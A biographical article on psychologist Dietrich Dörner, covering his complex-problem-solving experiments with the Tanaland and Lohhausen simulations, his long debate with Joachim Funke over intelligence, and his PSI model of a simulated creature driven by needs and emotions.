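# Dietrich Dörner: his career from complex problem solving to simulated minds

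## Training, early posts and the first simulated country (1938–1979)

Dietrich Dörner, born in Berlin in 1938, is a German psychologist who spent most of his career at the University of Bamberg. He became known for experiments in which people govern a simulated country or town, usually with bad results. He later built PSI, a simulated creature whose needs and emotions steer its thinking. The two projects are closely related. In a Berlin lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and acting in uncertainty and complexity"), Dörner (1983) explained that he cared less about which traits go with good or bad performance than about finding an "erzeugendes System" (generating system), a model of information processing, mathematical as far as possible, that could predict or simulate what a good or bad participant would do. His participants grew angry, felt helpless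 and avoided their problems, so a model that made their mistakes would need something like feelings as well as the ability to reason.

Dörner described how he came to psychology in *Rein in die Psychologie! Und wieder raus?* (2017) ("Into psychology! And out again?"), a chapter in a collection of self-portraits by eighteen psychologists. By the end of the 1960s he was working on theory in Kiel, where he issued *Modelle und Theorienbildung in der Psychologie* (1969), an institute script on models and theory building in psychology. *Dietrich Dörner*, his entry on the website of the scholarly academy Academia Europaea, lists no degrees and begins with his first chair, in cognitive psychology at Düsseldorf from 1973 to 1974. He then worked in the department of cognitive psychology at Giessen until 1979, and the simulated country dates from those years.

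Dörner's first book came out in 1974. The Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, the institute for advanced study that hosted the 1983 lecture, lists it with a subtitle that includes the phrase "attempts at a cybernetic theory" and refers to the elementary processes of thinking. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. So Dörner was already treating thought as a mechanism one could write down when he began to put people in charge of simulated countries.

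### From puzzles to complex problems

In those years psychologists studied problem solving largely with puzzles. A typical one is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Such a problem is well-defined, meaning that the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves are all clear. The experimenter also knows that the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or seven for three disks, and can count how many extra moves a person makes.

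Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two American pioneers of research on thinking as information processing, had turned this kind of problem into a programme for the whole field. Their General Problem Solver was a piece of software that compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an operation that would reduce it. They intended it for any problem that one could state in well-formed formulas. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, called it in hindsight a "special problem solver", because it could deal only with well-defined problems in a closed space. (Joachim Funke, a psychologist at Heidelberg, had by then been arguing with Dörner for more than forty years. This was their first joint paper.)

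Dörner's objection to puzzles dates from the 1970s. In *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen* ("On problem solving in very complex domains of reality"), Dörner and Reither (1978) complained that the usual laboratory tasks were one-sided. Buchner (1995) explains in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* that chess and the disk puzzle are too simple, hide nothing and stay the same while the solver thinks, whereas political, economic and technical problems are complex, partly hidden and constantly changing. In their later paper, Dörner and Funke take their case against chess from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. Prince Andrei tells Pierre that a chess player knows what a knight can do, but that on a battlefield a body of troops may beat a much larger one or lose to a much smaller one, and nobody can know beforehand which. A commander therefore has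 to fill in what he cannot see, and researchers who study only chess players cannot observe how people do this or where they go wrong.

Worry about the state of the world also lay behind the research. *The Limits to Growth*, which used computer models to warn of a collapse of the world economy and population, had appeared in 1972, and Dörner and Funke place the beginnings of their field in the climate it created. In his Berlin lecture, Dörner described a giant deer of the Ice Age whose antlers, three metres wide, were splendid weapons but fatal in the undergrowth. Human beings can imagine surroundings other than their own, he said, and so have built a dense network of technical and economic links. He asked whether they might now be as badly fitted to that network as the deer was to the undergrowth. He thought this possible because people store linked knowledge very well over the long term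 but can take in very little new information at a time, and a fast-changing system requires them to take in a lot.

The kind of task he had in mind is now called a complex problem, and researchers usually describe it by five features. The owner of a small café faces all of them. The first is complexity, the large number of variables she has to manage, including prices, wages, opening hours, the menu, the suppliers and the lease. The second is connectivity, which means that these variables affect one another. If she raises prices, fewer guests come and more of the fresh food spoils. The third is dynamics, which means that things change even when she does nothing. Milk goes sour, and a rival opens across the street. The fourth is intransparency, because she cannot see why her regulars have stayed away or whether the cook is looking for another job. The fifth is polytely, from the Greek for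 "many goals", which may be unclear or conflict with one another. She wants a profit, a contented staff and her evenings free, and cannot fully have all three. Complex problem solving is the field that studies how people handle such tasks.

Dörner told his Berlin audience why the alternatives to studying this in a laboratory fell short. Politicians and managers dislike being watched at work, and their biographies contain gaps and falsifications. Pub talk and letters to the editor mainly show that ordinary citizens take politicians for fools or villains and believe they could do much better themselves. Dörner let ordinary citizens try, though he admitted that this was a dubious method for serious science because his participants were playing a game. The game was what psychologists now call a microworld, a computer simulation of a small piece of reality that a participant governs in an experiment.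 The participant makes a decision, the computer works out the consequences, and the participant has to live with them in the next round.

### Tanaland

The first of Dörner's simulated worlds to become famous was a developing country called Tanaland (spelled "Tamaland" in the printed lecture). He worked on it with Franz Reither, who later helped write the Lohhausen book. Dörner, Reither and a colleague named Drewes gave a first short report at the German psychologists' congress in Salzburg in 1974. *Wie Menschen eine Welt verbessern wollen und sie dabei zerstören* ("How people want to improve a world and destroy it in the process") introduced it to readers of a popular science magazine in 1975. The full paper followed in 1978.

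Tanaland was a medium-sized simulation. Funke, in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, counts 54 variables in it, against 24 in a simulated tailor's workshop that other researchers used. The best-known version of the experiment comes from Dörner's later book for general readers, which Terse Systems' *The Logic of Failure* (2011) summarises. Participants received dictatorial powers over an African region whose people lived from crops and from herds of cattle, sheep and goats. They were told to improve the inhabitants' wellbeing, but not what that meant. Six times over ten simulated years, they could review the situation and change their policies. Among other things, they could fertilise fields, improve medical care and install irrigation.

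Most participants began with food and medicine. Over the first three sessions, more children were born, fewer people died, and life expectancy rose. Then, typically around the 88th month, famine broke out. The farming population fell below its starting level, the herds died off, and the land was barren at the end. One participant did finish with a stable population and markedly better lives for the villagers, so the program did not make disaster inevitable.

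Leadership Reverie (2022) quotes Dörner's explanation that more food led to famine because the food supply grew in a straight line while the population grew exponentially. In an invented example, 1,000 people live on land that can feed 1,200. Fertiliser adds food for another 50 people each year, so after t years there is food for 1,200 + 50t. Better medicine allows the population to grow by 7 per cent a year, to 1,000 × 1.07ᵗ. After three years there is food for 1,350 people and the population is 1,225. After five years the figures are 1,450 and 1,403, so a governor who looks only at whether people have enough to eat still sees a success. After six years both figures are about 1,500, and after eight years more than 100 people have no food. Doubling the yearly gain in food only delays the shortage until about the fifteenth year, because a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage eventually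 overtakes one that grows in a straight line.

This explains a shortage, but not a population smaller than the original one, which requires damage to the land itself. Such damage was possible in Tanaland. The region had limited groundwater, and herds that grew too large grazed the pasture bare, and the topsoil eroded. A governor who watered the fields or let the herds multiply was therefore partly using up the region's water and soil, and once these were gone the land fed fewer people than before anyone had tried to help. According to Terse Systems, the runs tended to end with starving cattle, exhausted groundwater or more people than the harvest could feed. Each measure was sensible on its own, but medical care without family planning, or irrigation without attention to the water table, moved the trouble several years into the future and to a part of the system the participant was not watching.

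Participants could have asked for information that would have warned them of trouble, but most did not. They dealt with whatever complaint was in front of them and seldom asked why something had happened. They jumped between subjects or became absorbed in one. One man decided that irrigation was the answer and concentrated so hard on building it that he neglected everything else. Many held on to their first theory of how the country worked regardless of what the figures showed, and they tended to be most certain when they were most wrong. Dörner thought this happened because believing in a hypothesis relieves the discomfort of not knowing. Those who did well could tolerate that discomfort. They set clear priorities, made many small decisions in different areas and checked whether each had done what they expected.

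Dörner's team built the simulation so that most people would fail, targeting the points where they expected human judgement to be weak, so the results don't measure how often people fail in general. They can show how people fail, and the fact that it was only a game weakens that evidence less than one might think. Dörner reported that participants very quickly took these artificial worlds seriously and reacted with real anger, grief and joy. When told of a famine, some answered that the people would just have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren.

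### Thinking aloud, and a rival approach

Dörner could have seen from a final score that a participant had ruined Tanaland, but hardly why, so participants in his experiments did much of their work aloud. They questioned the experimenter, reasoned about the answers and announced decisions while a tape or video recorder ran. Psychologists call the general method thinking aloud, in which a person says whatever goes through their mind while working on a task and the researcher later analyses the transcript, or protocol. Dörner's group counted how often certain elements occurred, looked for recurring rhythms and calculated transition probabilities, such as how likely a participant was to follow a question with a decision or with another question. With these figures, researchers can distinguish a person who stays with a topic until it is settled from one who jumps between topics, even if both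 end up with the same harvest.

Many psychologists distrusted the method for years, and Dörner and Funke were still arguing for it in 2017. One good reason for caution came from a British study that Donald Broadbent published in 1977, at almost the same time as Tanaland. As Buchner recounts, people in the study managed a city's transport by changing the interval between buses and the price of parking. They controlled it satisfactorily but could not answer questions about how it worked. If people can act on knowledge they cannot put into words, a transcript will miss some of what guides them. This problem still affects Dörner's work, though less than that of researchers who take people's explanations of themselves at face value, because he also counts people's questions and decisions and looks at their order.

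Broadbent shared Dörner's discontent with existing research but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He built his city from just two simultaneous equations so that he could analyse the psychological processes involved. Buchner objects that simulations like Dörner's are mathematically intractable and have largely unknown properties, so an experimenter can hardly change one feature at a time. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, they also have no known best solution to measure people against. Dörner and Funke grant that experimental control gets harder as the environment gets more complex, but they answer that a task does not bring out the behaviour that needs explaining unless it overloads people, hides variables and changes on its own. Tanaland suggests they are right about discovering such behaviour, since nobody could have watched a governor lose a country to his irrigation scheme in a system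 of two equations, though Broadbent's simpler system was better suited to proving what causes behaviour.

In 1979 Dörner left Giessen for the chair of general psychology at Bamberg. His next large study centred on Lohhausen, a simulated small town with more than 2,000 variables.

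## Bamberg, the Lohhausen experiment and the Leibniz Prize (1979–1989)

Dörner's group wrote the Lohhausen program in Giessen, for the university's mainframe, before he had the Bamberg chair. A surviving printout is dated 28 November 1978. Decades later, Funke found his own fading copy, together with the manual for the experimenters. Funke's *Lohhausen* (2010) is a transcript of that manual with a short preface.

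Dörner published the study in 1983 with his colleagues Kreuzig, Reither and Stäudel, as a book on "dealing with uncertainty and complexity". He was a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin in 1982/83, and in a lecture there on 19 January 1983 he summarized what the mayors of Lohhausen did.

### Ten years as mayor

Forty-eight people, mostly students with no management experience, each governed the simulated town as mayor for 120 simulated months, over eight sessions totaling about ten hours. At the start they heard about large and small problems, including youth unemployment, a swimming pool that needed new tiles, and poor road and rail links. They could ask any question and make any decision, and an experimenter turned their decisions into numbers for the computer.

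The town had a watch factory, a bank, shops, schools and doctors. For each of eighteen occupational groups, from managers to apprentices, the program calculated how many people had work, what they earned and expected to earn, what they had saved and how satisfied they were. A mayor could change wages, working hours, pensions, taxes, interest rates, rents, the number of homes, the price of watches and the size of school classes. Many measures took time as well as money. A new desk for a bank clerk cost 10,000 marks and took half a year. The mayor could also pay consultants 500,000 marks to examine the bank. Half a year later, the mayor received a letter from a firm called "pro profit", signed by a Mr Raffke, whose name suggests greed. He recommended higher salaries for the managers and more short-term speculation, and the mayor had to decide whether this was good advice.

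Scoring such a town is hard, because it may have plenty of money but miserable citizens. The team picked seventeen core variables, and five experimenters independently rated each participant's results. People with no special knowledge also rated the results and largely agreed with the experimenters, so the team concluded that its measure of success did not depend on how an experimenter had got on with a participant. But Funke (1983) argued in *Einige Bemerkungen zu Problemen der Problemlöseforschung* ("Some remarks on problems of problem-solving research") that experts ought to see things that laypeople miss, so the agreement may mean that everyone simply looked at whether the curves went up or down.

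### What good and bad mayors did

Dörner showed his Berlin audience the curves of two participants code-named Konrad, who did well, and Marcus, who did badly. He attributed such differences to how people had worked.

Good and bad mayors differed first in how they handled vague goals. Such goals are usually stated as comparatives, such as making a suburb "more liveable" or a pedestrian zone "cosier". Dörner took a comparative as a sign that people did not know exactly what they wanted. The good mayors worked out what they meant by it and set priorities. The bad ones ran a kind of repair service, taking up whichever grievance was most glaring and dropping it as soon as a worse one appeared. The team measured this by correlating how a mayor distributed decisions over different areas in one session with how he or she did so in the next. A correlation near 1 means that the mayor kept the same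 priorities, and one near 0 means that the earlier session did not predict the later one. Good mayors had fairly high correlations and bad mayors low ones.

At first, successful and unsuccessful mayors asked questions in much the same way. As the years went by, the successful ones asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also tended to repeat the answers. Told that 353 young people had no training place, a good mayor would say something like "Aha, so 353 school leavers without a place". They stayed with a topic for long stretches and returned to the main question after going into details. Others, like the governors of Tanaland, either moved from subject to subject, which Dörner called "thematic vagabonding", or became absorbed in some small problem. Successful mayors also considered more often whether their own methods were working.

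Good mayors also made more decisions, both in total and per goal. To relieve a housing shortage, a good mayor might combine building with ways of paying for it, while a bad one took a single isolated step. Good mayors tended to make their decisions at the end of a session, when they could coordinate them, while bad ones made them throughout.

Some of those who failed became aggressive. Across Dörner's games, one participant turned a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire, and another threatened to execute workers for sabotage when factory output fell. Others withdrew from the task. They developed headaches, overslept and missed appointments, passed their problems on to other authorities, or suddenly wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment. Both kinds of reaction were significantly more common among unsuccessful participants.

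Dörner acknowledged that he compared the extremes to make the contrast vivid. Differences between a fairly good mayor and a fairly bad one would be smaller. The comparison also doesn't show whether the bad mayors' habits caused their towns' decline or resulted from it, since a declining town produces new emergencies every month and may drive even a methodical mayor from one to the next. The two groups' questions diverged only later, which fits this explanation as well as Dörner's. Poor habits and the town's decline probably made each other worse.

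By then he was also using real political decisions. In one case, participants took the role of the Social Democratic leaders of 1932, who had to choose between supporting Hindenburg for president and running their own candidate. In another, they were Louis XVI, facing demands to dismiss a minister who wanted to tax the nobility and clergy more heavily. (Dörner named Turgot and dated the episode to 1787, but Turgot had lost office in 1776.) He moved these situations to ancient China or some other distant setting so that participants could not simply remember what had happened. The cases had a real political structure, but no computer worked out what the decisions would have led to.

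### The quarrel over intelligence

Dörner reported in Berlin that intelligence did not explain why some mayors did better than others, and neither did previous education or whether they came from the sciences or the humanities. This was surprising even within his own group, since Kreuzig had written in 1979 that one should expect intelligence to matter a great deal in such demanding tasks. Dörner and Funke later wrote that success had depended instead on staying calm in a difficult situation and switching easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. The best predictor was Kreuzig's questionnaire of eighteen questions about how people control their own thinking. Its correlation with success was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the mayors' success.

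Funke, then a young researcher in Trier, suspected that the missing link with intelligence was a fault of measurement. If a score depends heavily on luck, nothing will predict it well. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the score),

where reliability runs from 0, pure chance, to 1, no error. Suppose that intelligence and success truly correlate at 0.5 and that the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. With a success score of reliability 0.8, a researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.42. With a reliability of 0.2 it would be 0.21, and in a small study that could easily look like nothing.

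He tested this on the tailor's workshop, a small simulated shirt business that Dörner had also devised and that had produced the same negative result. Funke gave an intelligence test to 105 psychology students, invited the top and bottom quarters to run the business for twelve simulated months, and got usable data from 48. Earlier studies had counted the months in which the firm's cash rose, so a participant who sensibly bought a machine every month scored poorly. Funke counted the months in which total capital rose, including machines, vans and stock. Fourteen participants played again two weeks later, and their first and second results correlated at only 0.20 on the old measure, compared with 0.80 on the new one.

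Intelligence again made no detectable difference on the old measure. On the new one, the more intelligent group averaged 3.96 good months and the less intelligent group 2.25. The effect was modest, with a correlation of 0.28, and the intelligence researcher Adolf Otto Jäger told Funke that it was not exactly intoxicating. It passed the lenient 10 per cent significance threshold that Funke had set beforehand but narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent. Kreuzig's questionnaire predicted almost nothing here. It did slightly better when people filled it in after playing, so it may partly reflect how they felt their attempt had gone.

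Funke's study does not settle the matter for Lohhausen. He had objected to dividing people into good and bad problem solvers after the event, but his own comparison also used extreme groups, chosen by intelligence. Leaving out the middle makes a correlation look larger, while using only fairly bright people makes it look smaller, and even his "low" group scored at about the 75th percentile of the test's general norms. He admitted that two of his changes brought the game closer to an intelligence test: he put more information on the screen, and he removed the experimenter, who in Lohhausen had to judge how exact an answer each question deserved. He did show that the earlier null result for the workshop rested on a score too unreliable to support it.

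The argument grew heated in the journals in 1983 and 1984. In *Joachim Funke verarbeitet Informationen* ("Joachim Funke processes information"), a tribute for Funke's seventieth birthday, Fritz, Hussy and Tobinski (2025) recall that he challenged the field's best-known researchers at the Vienna congress of 1984. He accused them of having little theory, no classification of problem types and poor methods, and he disputed their findings on intelligence. Yet in February of that year Dörner had posted him the complete Lohhausen program on paper, along with the experimenters' manual. Funke's *Diagnose der westdeutschen Problemlöseforschung in Form einiger Thesen* (1984), a set of theses on the state of the field in West Germany, was published with Dörner's comments. In 1986 Dörner introduced the idea of "operative intelligence", roughly the skill of using one's abilities as a situation requires,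 which Fritz and colleagues see as bringing the two positions together. Dörner later received an honorary doctorate from Heidelberg, where Funke had become professor, and Funke acquired the title "my dearest enemy".

Later figures support Funke on the main point. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 samples with more than 13,000 people, in which intelligence and complex problem solving correlated at 0.43. The correlation was 0.34 for simulations with many variables. Dörner's plain "no" was therefore wrong as a general rule, though a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences in success. Part of the remaining 88 per cent is measurement error, so calmness or self-control cannot explain all of it.

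Knowledge is another part of the explanation. Kyllonen and colleagues describe an experiment by Goode and Beckmann in which reasoning ability was closely related to performance if participants knew how the system's variables were connected, and only weakly if they did not. This helps explain Dörner's result, because the mayors of Lohhausen had to find out most of what they needed to know. It does not show that he had discovered a separate ability. Schoppek, Kluge and colleagues' *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach* (2018), the editorial to a collection of studies, reports that Süß and Kretzschmar found little reason to assume an ability beyond knowledge and reasoning.

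### How simple can a complex problem be?

Giving each person one simulated town is a poor basis for a school test, which needs many short tasks that every pupil can finish within a lesson or two. Researchers therefore built minimal complex systems, simulations with a handful of variables and often no familiar content. In *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms*, Funke (2014) describes the best-known version, MicroDYN, which he had helped to develop. Participants spend a few minutes moving controls to find out what they do, and then have to bring certain values to a target.

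In a very simple invented example, two controls, a and b, affect one value, y, according to the rule

y in the next round = y now + 2a − 3b.

A participant who sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0 sees y rise by 2. Setting only b to 1 makes y fall by 3. The participant now knows the whole system and can raise y by 10 by setting a to 5. Psychologists call this strategy "vary one thing at a time". It is unworkable in Lohhausen, because a mayor who tested one of the 2,000 variables each month would need more than 160 years, and the town would keep changing in the meantime. Funke argues that people have to fall back on what they already know about towns and hope that it applies.

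Scores on minimal complex systems correlate with intelligence at 0.59, far more closely than scores on the large simulations do. The 2012 round of PISA, the international comparison of school pupils, included tasks of this kind about ticket machines, mobile phones and MP3 players. By then Funke was worried about where the field was going. In January 2017 Funke, Fischer and Holt's *When less is less* argued that solving several simple problems is not complex problem solving, and in July Funke and Dörner made this argument together.

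Dörner and Funke object that the tests use stable, predictable systems that can be solved with a single strategy, varying one thing at a time. Participants soon stop solving problems and follow a routine, and Dörner and Funke find it hard to imagine a business manager working this way. They accept that a small system can be a good test, since some small nonlinear systems behave in bewildering ways. But in the systems used, the behaviour that had interested Dörner does not appear. Under pressure, people reflect less, take more risks, break rules and cling to sweeping hypotheses that they no longer test. They also bring habits from their own culture. In one comparison, Brazilians tended to accept the description of a problem as given, while Germans asked more about its background and were less hopeful of success. A three-minute exercise with two controls leaves little room for either kind of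 behaviour.

Kyllonen and colleagues describe a reasonable defence of the small tests by Greiff and Martin, who hold that small and large systems require the same ability and that large ones merely add knowledge of the subject, such as how a company works. Adding MicroDYN to a reasoning test also slightly improves predictions of school grades. MicroDYN is clearly better than Lohhausen for ranking thousands of pupils, a task for which Lohhausen was never practical. But a pupil's MicroDYN score is weak evidence of how that pupil would behave as mayor of a failing town, because the test leaves out the overload and the bad news.

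### The Leibniz Prize and "The Logic of Failure"

The quarrel did not damage Dörner's standing. In 1986 he received the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, which the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (German Research Foundation), Germany's main public research funder, had just created. The other first-year winners included the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the biologist Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard. The prize gives outstanding researchers a large sum to spend on further research of their choice without seeking approval for each project. The University of Bamberg's *Gottfried-Wilhelm-Leibniz-Preis* entry lists Dörner as a former director of its Institute of Theoretical Psychology.

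Dörner reached a much wider public with *Die Logik des Mißlingens* (1989), which appeared in English in 1996 as *The Logic of Failure*. It retells the Tanaland and Lohhausen experiments and describes the errors common to both. People act before clarifying their goals or noticing that two of them conflict. They treat a linked system as a set of separate problems and so overlook side effects. They judge a process by its present state and ignore how fast it is changing. Many also act "ballistically", giving an order and then not checking its results, as if they had fired a cannonball. Dörner traced these errors partly to the narrow limits of conscious thinking and partly to people's reluctance to look at results that would damage their belief in their own competence.

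The book applies this to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. During a safety test, the operators meant to reduce the reactor's output to about a quarter but overshot, and it fell to around 1 per cent. They brought it back up to only 7 per cent, where the reactor was unstable, and carried on with the test. Dörner saw the same oversteering in an experiment in which people controlled the temperature of a cold store by hand. Each adjustment took effect after a delay, so they kept turning the wheel and went too far. He stressed that the Chernobyl crew were experienced and well regarded. He thought they broke safety rules deliberately because doing so before had saved them trouble each time and caused no harm. He also thought that, as a successful team, they had stopped questioning one another.

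This reading relied on early accounts of the accident, which put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their report, withdrawing some of the charges of rule-breaking and giving much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when the operators inserted them to shut it down. The crew may well have misjudged a delayed and unstable process, as Dörner thought, but nobody had properly explained the reactor's most dangerous property to them.

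## From a theory of intentions to a simulated creature with needs (1983–2001)

After describing how the mayors of Lohhausen had behaved, Dörner used the second half of his Berlin lecture to explain why. He proposed a "generating system", a model meant to reproduce their behaviour. It covered how people choose between intentions, how they think about things they know little about, and how feeling helpless affects their thinking.

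### Why bread comes to mind at a quarter to six

People often have several things to do and cannot do them all at once. A mayor may face a budget shortfall, a shabby swimming pool and too few apprenticeships, and someone else may have a letter to write and a coat to fetch from the cleaner's. Dörner said that people sometimes plan the order but often trust that the right thing will occur to them at the right time, as when they suddenly remember at a quarter to six that they need bread.

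His theory of intention regulation was an attempt to explain such moments. An intention, in this theory, is a bundle of information in memory. It contains the present state of the problem, the goal, the time the job will take, the deadline, the importance of the matter and the person's estimated competence, meaning his or her own estimate of the chance of success. Each intention exerts a "selection pressure", and the one with the highest pressure controls what the person does. Dörner gave this formula:

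selection pressure = the smaller of w / (1 + e^(−a(t − T))) and w / (1 + e^(−b(T − t)))

Here w is the importance, t is the present time and T is a moment that depends on the deadline. The first expression is an S-curve that rises with time, and the second is one that falls. The numbers a and b, which depend on estimated competence, set how steep the curves are. Taking the smaller of the two expressions gives a curve that peaks at T.

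Suppose the baker closes at six and the walk takes fifteen minutes, so T, the last moment to set out, is 5:45. Let the importance be 10 and a and b both be 0.1 per minute. At 5:15 the rising curve is at 0.5 and the falling one at 9.5, so the pressure is 0.5. At 5:45 both curves are at 5. At 5:55 the rising curve has reached 7.3, but the falling one and the pressure are both at 2.7, because the trip is now probably pointless. If writing the letter has a steady pressure of 3, the trip interrupts it at about 5:37. Someone who has not left by 5:54 goes back to the letter.

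Once a person starts a task, the pressure stays at its maximum as long as the work goes as expected, and drops to zero when the task is done. Setbacks lower it, and another intention may then take over. Dörner reported that he could change the whole course of work by altering estimated competence alone. When this value was high and stable, the model dealt with its intentions calmly and in a sensible order, but when it was low, the model jumped from one intention to the next or got stuck in unimportant details, as the bad mayors had done. Estimated competence is something like self-confidence, and Dörner said that his participants differed in it.

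The mayors also had to ask questions about a town they hardly knew. To ask sensible questions, they needed a rough idea of how things worked, and Dörner thought people got this idea by analogy. Someone may picture money in an economy as water flowing between containers, or work out the main steps in making refrigerators by thinking about how to roll a cigarette. The picture is usually wrong in places, but it helps people think of questions. Participants who did badly complained repeatedly that nothing occurred to them. Dörner suspected that their memories lacked the right connections. To get from cigarettes to refrigerators, a person needs many concrete images and abstract ideas, such as "production", that connect them. People who can do this seldom run out of things to try, so their estimated competence stays fairly steady.

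When estimated competence collapses, an emergency reaction becomes likely. People cut their thinking short and take the first option that looks usable. They fall back on familiar habits and stop revising their beliefs, even when events contradict them. Dörner considered this a sound way to deal with a sabre-toothed tiger but a poor one when news of the danger arrives by telex. People in this state also become readier to attack, flee or give up, whatever the problem is. He set the probability of an emergency reaction at

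p = 1 − estimated competence.

Here p is the probability, as a mayor estimates it, that a measure will fail. It is 0.2 for a mayor who gives the measure an 80 per cent chance of working, and 0.7 for one who gives it a 30 per cent chance. Dörner expected mainly aggression at low values of p, with flight and resignation replacing it as p rose.

In the theory, failure lowers estimated competence, a low estimate makes action scattered or panicky, and such action leads to more failure. This loop would explain how a bad mayor's habits and the town's decline could make each other worse.

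By January 1983 Dörner had put this into mathematical form and run it on a computer. He said the output looked as if it came from a human being. That is a modest test for a model built to reproduce behaviour its author had already seen, and Dörner left open whether it could predict what anyone would do. He also did not know whether it would lead to training methods or tests. Another gap in the theory was that every intention came with an importance, but Dörner did not explain why anything should be important to the system.

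### Berlin and back to Bamberg

In 1988 Dörner published a paper with Schaub, Stäudel and Strohschneider on a broader model, a "system for action regulation", with a subtitle about the interaction of emotion, cognition and motivation. Harald Schaub became one of his main partners on PSI. Schaub is now an adjunct professor at Bamberg and, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Harald Schaub*, runs the academy of IABG, a German technology company.

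In 1989 Dörner gave up his Bamberg chair to direct the Max Planck Project Group on Cognitive Anthropology in Berlin. Cognitive anthropology studies how people in different cultures think, and how far their thinking is the same everywhere. The Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, used temporary project groups mainly to try out a field before deciding whether to found an institute for it. Dörner led the group with Stephen Levinson, a linguist who had taught at Cambridge since 1975, according to his curriculum vitae, *Stephen C. Levinson* (2019).

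The society dissolved the group after two years. Levinson took a research group of the same name to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. According to the institute's *Former Departments and Groups*, his researchers developed standard materials there for comparing how languages express meaning. Dörner returned to Bamberg. According to Academia Europaea, he directed the Institute for Theoretical Psychology there from 1991 until 2005. Frank Detje, who co-wrote the most complete short account of PSI, also worked there.

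PSI is usually written as the Greek letter Ψ, a common symbol for psychology. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), which applies the theory to simulated groups, expands the name as "person-system interaction".

### A steam engine on an island

Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, had called for a unified theory of cognition. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The life of Ψ"), written around 2001, Dörner, Schaub and Detje reply that this would not be enough, because nobody thinks for long without getting annoyed at a dead end or feeling proud of an idea. A person who finds a problem insoluble may end up wanting only to avoid looking foolish. Dörner and his colleagues therefore built a complete but very simple creature.

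The creature is a simulated steam engine on wheels, with one large eye and two pairs of nose-like organs for smelling moisture and oil. It lives on an island with 45 places that differ in their trees, flowers, ponds, caves and heaps of stone. It can move in eight compass directions and take, sift, suck, hammer or shake what it finds. Some actions work only under certain conditions. For example, going east from a place with a tree and a puddle may succeed only if two tufts of grass also grow there. The creature gets water from puddles and fuel from the oil in sunflowers and hazelnuts. In some places, falling rocks damage its shell. It starts out knowing none of this. Dörner and colleagues chose a steam engine to show that their principles were general enough to bring to life something not normally alive.

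They picture the creature's needs as leaking tanks. Each tank has a set level, and a need is the signal that the actual level has moved away from it. Water and energy run down as the engine works. Avoiding pain, the third bodily need, depends on sensors that register damage. The signal grows logarithmically with the size and duration of the shortfall, so it climbs steeply at first and then more slowly.

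The remaining needs are for information. Certainty rises when something happens as predicted and falls when it does not. Being soaked by a thunderstorm raises a walker's certainty if he saw it coming. Competence rises when the creature satisfies a need or its action has an effect, even a destructive one such as wrecking a telephone box. It falls when needs persist or actions fail. Affiliation is the need for signs of acceptance, such as a smile. This need matters little when the creature is alone on an island. In *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI* ("The agent-oriented, socionic approach with PSI"), Dörner, Levi and colleagues planned to give it to several creatures at once to see whether they would form bonds, groups and conflicts.

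Only one need can steer the creature at a time. The program multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of satisfying it and picks the need with the largest product. In an invented example, thirst has a strength of 0.8, but the creature barely remembers the way to water, so it puts its chance of finding any at 0.3. Hunger has a strength of 0.5 and a chance of 0.7 because sunflowers are close by. The products are 0.24 for thirst and 0.35 for hunger, so the creature goes for the sunflowers. If it comes across a puddle on the way, its chance of getting water may rise to 0.9. The product for thirst is then 0.72, and thirst can take over.

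This is recognisably the intention regulation of 1983, and estimated competence still helps determine which intention the creature acts on. But an intention's importance no longer has to be set from outside. It now comes from the level of a tank, which matters because the engine stops without water or fuel. Dörner and colleagues write that the creature strives, in the first instance, only to remain able to strive.

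### Remembering, planning and getting bored

PSI has a single memory instead of separate short-term and long-term stores. The program records what the creature perceives and does as one continuous thread, most of which soon decays. When a need arises or eases, the program strengthens the links that led up to that moment, and using a link later strengthens it again. Each strengthening changes a link's strength from s to (√s + V)², and each step of forgetting changes it from s to √(s² − Z), where V and Z are constants.

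Stronger links gain more from use and lose less from disuse. With V at 0.02, use raises a link of 0.05 to 0.059 and a link of 0.15 to 0.166. With Z at 0.02, one step of disuse lowers a link of 0.9 only to 0.889, but it lowers a link of 0.2 to 0.141, and a second step reduces that weaker link to zero. The link of 0.9 would last about forty steps without use.

Forgetting is also useful because it produces abstract ideas, which the 1983 theory of analogy required but did not explain. As details drop out of a remembered scene, more scenes match what is left, and the creature begins to treat similar places as the same, sometimes mistakenly.

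When a need takes control, the program first searches memory for a complete route to a goal. If it finds none, it tries to join remembered pieces into a new route. If that fails, the creature tries things out, preferring actions it has not yet used in that place. The basic search operation lists the actions possible from the present situation and the steps that lead to the goal, then looks for an overlap. Dörner and colleagues trace this idea back to his first book, published in 1974. They do not think it captures the core of human thinking, because the program cannot examine and change its own way of thinking.

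In a run in a simplified world, the creature moved clumsily at first, often hurt itself and had nearly died of thirst by the hundredth time step. It later began to plan and eventually travelled between water and fuel along two fixed routes. Competence rises more when the creature satisfies a large need, but on these reliable routes no need had time to grow large, so its competence slowly sank. It then left its route to explore, and the authors give it the words "how boring it is here". Exploring can save it later if a puddle dries up.

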